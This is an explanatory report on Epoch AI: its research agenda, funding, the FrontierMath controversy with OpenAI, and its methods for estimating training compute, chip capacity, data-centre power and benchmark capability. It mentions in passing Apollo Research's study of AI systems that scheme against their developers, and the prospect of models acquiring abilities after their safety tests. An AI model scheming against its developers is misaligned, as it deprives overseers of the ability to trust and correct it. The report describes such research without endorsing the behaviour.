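# Epoch AI's research areas and guiding questions on AI trends

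## What Epoch AI asks and how its questions changed

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that collects data on artificial intelligence and uses it to study where the technology is heading. It maintains public databases of AI models, chips and data centres, runs its own tests of new models, and builds economic models of what widespread automation might do. Governments, journalists, investors and AI companies use its numbers.

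Epoch AI began as a spare-time project. Jaime Sevilla, a Spanish researcher, started a doctorate in AI at the University of Aberdeen in 2020. He told Henshall (2024), for the TIME profile *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, that he was surprised to find nobody systematically analysing recent trends in machine learning. He and Pablo Villalobos, who had heard Sevilla give a talk on AI while at school, went through hundreds of papers and recorded how much computing power and data each important model had used. Sevilla then paused his doctorate and called for volunteers. *Making sense of AI*, Epoch AI's current research page, dates the volunteer group to 2021. The group published its findings in early 2022, philanthropic donors took an interest, and the volunteers formed an organisation that April.

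For its first years Epoch was legally part of Rethink Priorities, a research charity. It became an independent nonprofit with its own board in early 2025 and ended that year with 21 full-time staff.

### The basic terms

Training sets a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, by running many calculations over data. Epoch counts those calculations in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, and inference compute is the computation used to run it afterwards. Text data comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, Sevilla told the podcaster Daniel Filan that Epoch estimated the training compute of Google's Gemini Ultra at around 5×10^25 FLOP, and that the estimate could be off by a factor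 of five.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data or training compute. Better algorithms and data also reduce error. Software progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability (Epoch's earlier papers call it algorithmic progress). Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from software progress. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, a model trained at the end of that year has three times the effective compute of one trained with the same number of FLOP at the start.

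A frontier model is one of the largest or most capable models at the time of its release. Epoch's 2024 study of compute growth defined frontier models as the top ten by training compute. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch counts different kinds of chips in H100-equivalents, each equal in computing capacity to one Nvidia H100 chip. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for a model's capability, which Epoch estimates from results on many benchmarks (standard tests).

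### From a date to a set of trends

Epoch AI announced itself in June 2022 with a mission to "clarify when and how transformative AI capabilities will be developed". Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The founders thought that grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers all needed to know both when and how. The "how" includes what forecasters call takeoff speed, or how quickly AI goes from moderately useful to transformative.

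The founders planned two lines of work. One would gather data on two decades of machine learning, explain the trends and extrapolate them. The other would build quantitative forecasting models with tools from economics and statistics. The founders planned to use numbers from the trends in the models, and to use the models to identify which trends deserved attention. The first outputs fit this plan closely. They were a dataset on the training compute of more than 100 models and explanations by the researcher Anson Ho of two existing forecasts of transformative AI.

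By January 2024 the one big question had become many. *Some open questions of AI forecasting* (Sevilla, 2024) lists 31 entries under three headings: training requirements, drivers and bottlenecks in AI, and societal impacts. Sevilla wrote the list quickly, not as an official agenda, and called it "short and opinionated". Stars mark the questions that some colleagues found most interesting.

The old question about a date remains under the first heading, in a starred entry on how to estimate the training requirements of AI that could replace people in nearly all economic tasks. Combining an estimate of the compute needed with a growth rate for compute gives a date. Almost half of the list is under drivers and bottlenecks, where the questions are more technical. They include "What are the limits to algorithmic innovation?" and whether a better algorithm saves the same multiple of compute on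 a small model as on a large one, which Epoch's calculations had assumed. Sevilla also asked, "What trends can we observe in inference compute?", well before that became a standard topic. The societal entries cover wages, how many years open-weight models lag behind the frontier, and whether there is any real evidence that fast growth destabilises institutions.

Around the middle of 2024, Epoch AI described four research areas on its website: trends in machine learning, the economics of AI automation, algorithmic progress, and data. In an interview released that October, Filan asked Sevilla for the biggest open questions. Sevilla began with when AI would reach different levels of automation and how fast the world would move from a little automation to a lot. This is still the 2022 question about timing, but with a range of automation levels instead of a single threshold.

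Epoch AI's current research page has three areas. Drivers covers the inputs to AI and what might constrain them, progress covers capabilities, and impacts covers effects on the economy and the wider world. Epoch AI describes these areas in prose and gives no official list of guiding questions there. The page does not use the phrase "transformative AI."

The closest recent equivalent is Epoch AI's August 2026 newsletter, *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*. Greg Burnham, who wrote it, presents the nine questions as his own but says they motivate much of Epoch's benchmarking. Epoch publishes such newsletters as commentary by individuals, which may not represent its views.

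Burnham first asks, "Can AI do my job?" Most benchmarks test narrow tasks, such as fixing a bug, while jobs are messy and open-ended. In Epoch's polling, people who use AI at work mostly use it for part of a task. He then asks whether AI is improving in areas where it is likely to have a large economic effect, such as cybersecurity or operating a computer. He also asks how consistent the gap is between leading and trailing models, which matters for the rivalry between the US and China and for whether the leading developers can earn enough to pay for their data centres.

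"Why are benchmark scores all correlated?" is the most interesting of the nine questions for anyone who relies on the ECI. A mundane possibility is that companies buy training data for every domain separately, so all the scores rise together. The other is that models have some underlying general ability, loosely like IQ in humans. Rising scores would mean different things in the two cases, and Burnham does not claim to know which is right.

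The remaining questions are about what drives capabilities. "Can AI do AI R&D?" is about whether growth could run away as AI systems speed up the research that improves them. This is hard to test from outside AI companies because the most consequential research happens inside them and realistic experiments need a lot of expensive hardware. Burnham also asks whether AI can learn on the fly, since a model that improves with practice after release could gain abilities its safety tests didn't cover. The last three questions are what models gain from more inference compute, how far reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) carries over to unfamiliar tasks, and whether AI can have new ideas.

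Several of these questions were already on Sevilla's list in some form, including those about the lag of open models, inference, and the transfer of skills between subjects. The question about AI research also continues the "how" of 2022, but the "when" has become less prominent.

Epoch has also added many other topics. During 2025 it began tracking clusters of AI chips and the construction of the largest data centres, using satellite images and permits, and in January 2026 it added chip sales, according to its annual report (Epoch AI, 2026). Epoch AI's *Topics* now also lists energy, the workforce and "the global balance of power" as themes. In autumn 2026, *The Epoch Brief* listed work on chip smuggling through Malaysia, how Chinese AI companies make money, and how people use ChatGPT (Stewart, 2026). A month later it added chip imports by country and biologists' use of language models (Bogaart,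 Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

None of these documents explains why Epoch AI moved away from predicting a date. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla says more generally that Epoch often changes focus to keep up with a fast-moving field. The early forecasts may also have been too imprecise to build on. Henshall reported that one Epoch model gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2033, while staff members' personal predictions ranged from a decade to a century. Other groups now do more of the date forecasting. Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, both told Epoch AI that they use its figures as parameters in their own work on timelines.

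### Choosing projects and paying for them

According to Sevilla's 2025 account, Epoch chooses partners by considering whether the project will deepen the understanding of AI and whether the partner makes important decisions about AI, as a government department does. It also considers whether it can publish the results and whether it will learn something from the partner. Epoch should charge at least as much as industry consultants do, so that donors do not subsidise clients. On its page *Our funding*, Epoch has since added the test of whether it keeps full editorial independence over anything it can publish.

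Most of Epoch's money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has given about $47.8 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Other donations with published amounts total roughly $2.2 million. Coefficient also uses Epoch's work heavily, as Muehlhauser's comment shows, which gives it a reason to want accurate numbers. But Epoch depends on Coefficient so much that it would struggle to survive a falling-out.

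Paid work makes up the rest. Clients include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, the EU AI Office, the British government's technology department and the hedge fund Bridgewater. Epoch sometimes assesses a client's own products, as when xAI and Google DeepMind commissioned evaluations of their models' mathematical ability in 2025. Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, so that it has more resources in the scenarios where its work matters most. The reasoning is sensible, but the investments give Epoch a financial stake in the industry it forecasts.

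### Neutrality, and whether the work speeds up AI

Epoch does not make policy recommendations or lobby. It may estimate how many developers a rule would affect, and point out that a compute threshold must rise for the rule to stay narrow, but it does not say whether the rule is good. It is also officially neutral on whether advancing AI benefits society, and says its staff are split on the question.

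Epoch's neutral data may still have influenced policy. President Biden's executive order on AI placed extra requirements on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Sevilla told Filan that he did not know how officials chose that figure, but he had "a big suspicion" that they had looked at Epoch's data and picked a level that no model had yet reached.

In the public discussion of the June 2022 announcement, a reader asked how Epoch decided what to publish, given that charts of AI's growth could encourage companies to scale up faster. The Economist had just featured Epoch's work under the title "The blessings of scale". Epoch replied that any staff member could object to a planned publication. The staff would then discuss it and, if they could not agree, consult trusted partners. In at least three cases, the team had dropped a project or cut information from an article because of such concerns.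 Epoch also argued that the AI safety field had become too secretive, and that talk of scaling would have little effect on big companies, which already had huge incentives to invest.

Two years later Sevilla conceded to Filan that a better understanding of AI does help people build it, "to an extent", but said that companies already knew much of what Epoch published. Filan cited forecasting research in which outsiders who took the task seriously matched intelligence analysts with access to secrets, and asked whether Epoch might understand the trends better than the companies do. Sevilla agreed to some extent, because Epoch looks at the forest while companies look at the trees. That answer is in tension with his first, since Epoch's publications tell the companies something new if Epoch sees things they miss. Sevilla did not claim to have settled the matter, and said that on some days he favoured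 going slower and on others faster.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI

Epoch's reputation for neutrality suffered most over FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that it announced in November 2024 as a test for AI models. Epoch kept the problems private and told the mathematicians who wrote them not to email about them. On 20 December, OpenAI presented its o3 model with a score of just over 25%. Models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2%, Fortune (2025) reported. Unlike the four earlier versions, the version of the FrontierMath paper that went online the same day included a line thanking OpenAI for its support.

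In January 2025, an Epoch contractor complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that contributors had not known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments. He wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and said the company had agreed verbally not to train on them.

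Epoch then set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had all the statements and solutions, except the solutions to a holdout set of 50 problems, which Epoch would keep to itself. Epoch also admitted that the contract had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, but it had done so inconsistently.

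Besiroglu wrote about the holdout set as if it existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician said the team was still developing it. The mathematician believed o3's score was legitimate but could not vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test.

A promise not to train on the problems also addresses only part of the complaint. Several commenters pointed out that a company that can run the test whenever it likes can use the scores to choose between experimental models, without training on the problems. OpenAI had this option, unlike its rivals. One commenter who helped explain this worry still thought FrontierMath did more good than harm, because the public learned more about what AI could do.

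In June 2025 Sevilla acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in its models' FrontierMath results. Epoch AI committed to keep ownership of future benchmarks, give AI companies equal access to them, tell every contributor about the funding and name the funders at release. The older arrangement still applied to Tier 4, a harder set of 50 problems that OpenAI had already commissioned, but Epoch held back 20 of them, a much larger share than before.

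### The departures to Mechanize

In April 2025, three months after his apology, Besiroglu announced Mechanize, a start-up that aims to "enable the full automation of the economy". Its business is creating data and simulated workplaces that AI systems can use to learn jobs. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, named two other Epoch researchers who were joining him, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. Sevilla later said that three employees in total had joined Besiroglu.

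Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, responded by calling Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic took the news as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had been contributing directly to work on frontier capabilities. That inference goes further than the evidence. The departures show what some of Epoch's staff believed about automation, but not that Epoch had run its research for the benefit of AI developers.

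Sevilla replied that Epoch hires people with very different beliefs and that some will leave to act on them. Marius Hobbhahn, another co-founder, had gone in nearly the opposite direction and started Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers. Sevilla added that if former employees want to make money from work they did at Epoch, Epoch may negotiate a deal with them at a fair price.

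## Counting compute, chips, costs and power

Epoch AI bases its forecasts on estimates of the operations, chips, money and electricity used to train AI models. Its oldest database covers models back to 1950. Developers often leave out the details, so the records have large gaps. Of 3,731 models, Epoch AI has training compute figures for 1,429 and training cost figures for only 225.

### Training compute

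If a developer does not report a model's training compute, Epoch usually estimates it in one of two ways. One is to count the operations. Running a token through a model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six per parameter per token. Meta's Llama 2-70B has 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × (7×10^10) × (2×10^12) = 8.4×10^23 FLOP.

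The other method starts from the hardware. Training Llama 2-70B took 1,720,320 hours of Nvidia A100 chip time, and each chip has a top speed of about 3.12×10^14 operations per second. Chips in large training runs typically achieve only 30 to 50% of their top speed because they lose time waiting for data. Assuming 40%, the total is 1,720,320 hours × 3,600 seconds × (3.12×10^14) × 0.4, or 7.7×10^23 FLOP. The two answers are within 10% of each other, but few developers document a model this well. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware method usually involves guessing what share of their top speed the chips achieved.

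Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected such estimates for 123 milestone models. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 20 months, roughly as fast as chips improved. After 2010, it doubled about every six months. OpenAI had calculated a shorter doubling time of 3.4 months in 2018, but from only 15 systems.

The third era in the title began in late 2015 with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. A group of corporate models then used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models of the time, and their compute doubled about every ten months. This is the least secure part of the paper, because the group had fewer than 20 models, and the researchers chose them by intuition and found a statistical justification afterwards. They said they were not confident in the distinction.

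In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as much data. It replaced the intuitive grouping with the top-ten definition of frontier models. It also tracked "notable" models, which are highly cited, widely used, historically important or the best at some benchmark when they appeared. The growth rate depends on the group and the period:

| Models | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
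| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× |
| Top ten | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× |
| Top ten, without two AlphaGo versions | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× |
| Top ten, with those versions | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3× |

Epoch summarised this as growth of four to five times a year. The two 2017 versions of AlphaGo, Master and Zero, used most of their compute on simulated games. Epoch's original estimates for both were so high that growth looked faster before 2017 and slower afterwards. Epoch has since cut both estimates drastically. Its later list puts AlphaGo Zero at 6.5×10^20 FLOP, about a tenth of what Google's translation model had used a year earlier. If the revised estimates are right, neither version was an outlier.

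Epoch also checked the trend against GPT-4. OpenAI used about 3×10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3, which came out in May 2020. If training compute grew four times a year, it would have risen almost 50-fold by GPT-4's release in March 2023, to roughly 10^25 FLOP. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2×10^25. This match is weaker evidence for the trend than it seems, because the data used to estimate the growth rate included GPT-4. With data only up to June 2020, Epoch found growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times at the frontier. Extrapolating at those rates gives about 8×10^24 to 7×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.

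According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. Epoch now bases this estimate on the top five models instead of the top ten. Compute has grown mainly because developers use more chips at once, though training runs have also become longer and chips faster.

### Parameters, chip prices and training costs

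The researchers who founded Epoch studied parameter counts before they studied compute. In 2021 they found that model sizes had doubled every 18 to 24 months since 2000, but that language models had doubled every four to eight months after a jump between 2016 and 2018. In 2022 they described a "parameter gap", with many language models under 20 billion parameters and many over 70 billion, but few in between. They suspected that models in the gap were poor value, because going past 20 billion parameters required new ways of splitting the work between chips. Developers who wanted to beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, also tended to go straight to larger sizes.

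Models on Epoch AI's later list have since filled the gap, including Falcon-40B, Yi-34B and Qwen2.5-32B, whose names give their sizes in billions of parameters. Parameter counts have also become harder to interpret, since many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion for each token. Epoch's compute formula counts only the parameters in use.

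Epoch AI calculates that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year, after inflation. This measure is based on the chips customers actually buy, so it changes when they switch to a new generation. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending.

Epoch's older measures compared the specifications and prices of leading chips without accounting for how many were sold. On that basis, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected gains of about 30% a year, close to an earlier estimate of 40%. The rise to 49% is therefore not good evidence that progress has accelerated. The new series also covers only about three years and includes one big jump, so the result depends heavily on the start and end dates.

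All of these measures use the speed listed on a chip's specification sheet, which is only a rough guide to its performance in practice. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while plain computing capacity had grown 2.6 times.

Epoch estimates the cost of a training run by spreading the price of the hardware over its useful life, charging the run for its share and adding the cost of energy. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* showed training costs for the largest models growing 2.4 times a year, with chips making up about half the cost. The November 2026 dashboard shows growth of 3.5 times a year. This is consistent with the other current figures. If compute grows five times a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute each year, costs should grow about 3.4 times a year.

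These costs cover the final training run but not the experiments before it, which can cost far more. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), xAI's Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train. OpenAI's total spending on computing for research and training was on track to reach about $9 billion that year, up from about $5 billion in 2024. Serving customers adds to the cost. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

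### Power and the largest data centres

Epoch estimates the peak power used in training from the number of chips and their rated power, with allowances for the rest of the server and for cooling. For Llama 2-70B, which used 1,000 chips rated at 400 watts each, the estimate is about 0.8 megawatts, twice the rated power of the chips alone.

The power needed to train frontier models has doubled each year, while their training compute has grown about fourfold each year. Epoch AI gives three reasons for the difference. Over ten years the hardware became 12 times as energy-efficient, and less precise number formats brought another eightfold gain. Training runs also became four times as long, which spreads the same work over more time.

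Cottier (2026) found in *Largest AI Data Center* that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, when xAI's Colossus 1 opened in Memphis. In November 2026 the largest site was Colossus 2, also in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

Epoch AI estimated that an earlier record holder, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had a computing capacity of about 700,000 H100-equivalents and required 1.1 gigawatts of power and $35 billion in capital. A gigawatt can power roughly a million American homes. Sites of this size take about two years to build.

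### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch estimates the world's total computing capacity from chip sales. Companies often don't disclose exact sales figures, so Epoch relies on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The first release of this data, in January 2026, showed more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* says those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting the servers and buildings around them. The capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch says the hints of a further slowdown are not statistically significant.

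At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned around a quarter.

Companies often use AI chips they don't own, so Epoch estimates use separately from ownership. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from its rival xAI. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts this to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 10 to 15% of the chips then in operation.

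OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million. Even with the frontier laboratories at Google and Meta, the total was probably less than half of the world's supply. The rest supports smaller AI developers, systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see, and models for biology or robotics, among other uses.

Epoch warns that these figures are more tentative than its usual data. It had to guess what share of their chips Google and Meta each use for frontier AI (about half) and how long new chips take to go into service. Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if that delay is three months, or 12 million if it is six.

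### Models above the legal thresholds

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need closer attention. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for models with "systemic risk" at 10^25 FLOP. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above that level, but it rated only nine of the estimates as high-precision. For some of the others it had no numerical estimate and inferred from the model's quality and its developer's resources that it must have reached the threshold. Epoch thought another 22 models were probably below the threshold but could not rule them out.

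President Biden's AI order, since revoked, set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. In May 2025 Epoch forecast how many notable models would pass it. Epoch projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of runs, then assumed that other models would be spread below the largest one much as they had been since 2010. The central forecast was 10 models by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, with low and high scenarios of 61 and 528 for 2030.

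So far the forecast looks too high. Epoch AI's list of notable models with compute estimates, which runs to September 2025, has only three above 10^26 FLOP: Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 may be a fourth, since Epoch's mid-2025 count included a speculative estimate of 1.5×10^26 FLOP for it. Some shortfall is unsurprising, because when Epoch tested its method on past data, the two-year forecasts of new models per year were off by five on average. The list also leaves out the last months of 2025 and every model without an estimate, so it cannot show whether companies trained fewer models this large than expected or just said less about them.

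Such counts can change just because a compute estimate is revised. Epoch estimated GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4×10^25 FLOP in the mid-2025 count and at 2.1×10^26 FLOP in the later list, which moved the model above the 10^26 line.

### What the counts miss

Many of Epoch AI's figures are rough, and it labels each entry by how far off it might be, with 90% confidence. "Confident" means within a factor of three, "likely" within a factor of ten, and "speculative" within a factor of about 31. Epoch uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative entry, because the estimate comes from secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training.

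When that information is also missing, Epoch can estimate a model's training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. In a test on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method does not work for reasoning models, which do extra computation before they answer and so score higher than their training compute would suggest.

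The problem is worst for recent closed frontier models, the ones people most want to know about. In May 2026 Epoch acknowledged that it had limited data on those released after early 2025. The figure of fivefold annual growth is therefore much better supported for the first half of the decade than for the most recent models.

More training compute also doesn't always mean a better model. Epoch thinks OpenAI very likely used less for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, released that February. Earlier GPT models had each used around 100 times as much as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* pointed out that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue that pattern.

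Epoch's explanation starts with post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. This stage used to take about 1% of the compute. In late 2024, developers found ways to teach reasoning during post-training that let them match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the earlier training. These methods were hard to apply to a model as large as GPT-4.5, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, so it used them on a smaller model. This account is plausible, but Epoch inferred it from outside the company. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, but that is hard to check because Epoch lacks data on closed models.

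Training compute can also be defined in more than one way. Epoch's figures cover the final training run, but OpenAI probably spent more compute on developing GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. GPT-5 can therefore look like a step down or a step up from GPT-4.5, depending on whether experiments are counted. If a large model writes the training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the large model's training should count as well. Lawmakers who set a compute threshold have to settle such questions, and Epoch's database can only follow one convention.

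### Who relies on the data

Many people use the counts despite these weaknesses. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, uses the model database in its history of AI, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*. Epoch AI also says that the British government and Stanford's AI Index, a yearly statistical report, cite its research. People discussing when AI will match humans use it too. The careers charity 80,000 Hours recorded a podcast episode on the subject in July 2026, and its *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists Epoch's data on capabilities, companies and computing capacity among its sources.

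Epoch's influence on the law is harder to establish. An official at Britain's technology department gave "support and input" to the forecast of models above the thresholds, which shows that the government was interested in the question. But in the forecast, Epoch treats the EU's threshold as an existing rule and does not claim to have helped set it. The only evidence of influence on the American threshold is Sevilla's suspicion that officials had looked at Epoch's data.

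## Estimating capability and software progress

More training compute doesn't always produce a better model, so Epoch uses benchmark results to measure capability separately. It compares capability with compute to estimate how fast AI software is improving.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may therefore have no useful test in common. The ECI links the tests using item response theory, a statistical method used to compare students who sat different exams. If some models took both an old test and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is. Epoch can then place models that took only one of the tests on the same scale.

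Each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. The WeirdML and ARC-AGI benchmarks have the same difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar ability better, but over a narrower range.

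Epoch estimates these numbers together, using only the benchmark scores and not release dates or training compute. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and scores for 264 models. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some of its safety researchers helped write it. However, Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the ECI as an independent product to which Epoch has full rights.

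In November 2026, Epoch switched to a Bayesian version of the ECI, which gives a range of plausible values for each model's capability. According to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. For example, Bogaart and colleagues reported a 72% probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The scores hardly changed, moving about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

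Within two weeks, Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the result depends on how Epoch records perfect scores. The new version assumes a distribution of scores that cannot include exactly 0 or 100%, so Epoch records a perfect score as 99.9%. This choice matters most for the best models, such as GPT-6 Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test that counts towards the ECI.

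A single score also hides differences between skills. When GPT-6 Astra took the overall lead in September 2026, it scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

### Faster progress and saturated tests

According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Extending the faster trend from GPT-5 gives a score of about 168 for November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. The gap could be a sign of further acceleration, but it comes from a single model.

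In April 2026, Epoch AI found that three of the four capability metrics it examined had accelerated. Agreement between metrics is weaker evidence when they share data, and the ECI includes results from METR, which measures how long a task (in human working time) a model can complete. ECI points are also hard to interpret. Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that depends on the formula being right. When the ECI launched, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's task length.

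FrontierMath is a good example of how quickly a hard test can become too easy. The best score on Tier 4, its hardest set, was about 5% at launch in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98%, so Tier 4 can no longer show which of the best models is better at mathematics.

The original FrontierMath also had many faulty problems. Epoch puts the error rate at 43% for Tiers 1 to 3 and 40% for Tier 4, so even a perfect model could have scored only about 57 to 60%. The early scores therefore understated the models' capabilities. Epoch has since released a corrected version and scales up the old scores before using them in the ECI.

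### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI estimates that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months, or 8 ECI points, behind the best closed ones. The previous estimate, from October 2025, was about three months. The two figures for 2026 are not fully consistent, because if the frontier advances by 14 points a year, it takes about seven months rather than four to gain 8 points.

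Critics argue that private benchmarks, which developers can't train for, show a longer lag. Epoch partly agrees. Some evidence suggests that developers of open-weight models optimise harder for well-known benchmarks, in which case the ECI understates the gap. Two of the more specialised results in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also suggest a longer lag. In October 2026, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on cybersecurity, and open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly. Four months is therefore probably an underestimate for some skills. But even a seven-month lag would leave governments little time to prepare before anyone could download a model with a dangerous capability.

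### Benchmarks and real work

Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. The leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch repeated the test in November with six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest ECI scores. None of the six met the employee standard, as Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...* (2026).

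Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark results diverge from performance on real work. Benchmark designers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do, without comparing those models with people. They prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers sometimes train their models for the tests. Real tasks require a model to find the relevant context and use several tools. Epoch is one small research institute, so its results may not carry over to other workplaces. A model that falls short of the employee standard can still save an employee a lot of time.

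These results are a problem for forecasts that extrapolate from the ECI, which the technology writer Ramez Naam has criticised. A straight line can predict next year's score reasonably well, but it doesn't show which jobs a model with that score could do.

### Scaling laws and the choice between training and inference

To separate software progress from compute growth, researchers need to know how much compute helps by itself. The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained the Chinchilla model and published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* in 2022. Their formula for a model's error when predicting text is:

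L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (α and D have different meanings in the ECI formula). E is the error that would remain no matter how large the model and dataset became. The other two terms shrink as the model and dataset grow.

In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch reconstructed the data from one of DeepMind's charts and fitted the formula again. They found that DeepMind's published numbers fitted the data badly. The numbers also came with confidence intervals so narrow that DeepMind would have needed more than 600,000 training runs to justify them, when it had probably done fewer than 500. The exponents changed as follows:

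| | α (parameters) | β (data) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's fit | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Epoch's refit | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Because the exponents are nearly equal, a developer with more compute should increase parameters and data in about the same proportion, keeping roughly 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind had reached the same conclusion by two other methods and trained Chinchilla that way. The refit therefore supported DeepMind's advice and corrected the formula that had conflicted with it.

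The formula also shows how training compute can replace inference compute. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With Epoch's numbers, a model half that size would reach the same error if it trained on about 2.6 times as many tokens. Training would take 30% more compute, but running the model would take half as much compute per token. A developer with many customers would make that trade. By August 2025, developers were training recent open-weight models on about 20 times as much data per parameter as Chinchilla used.

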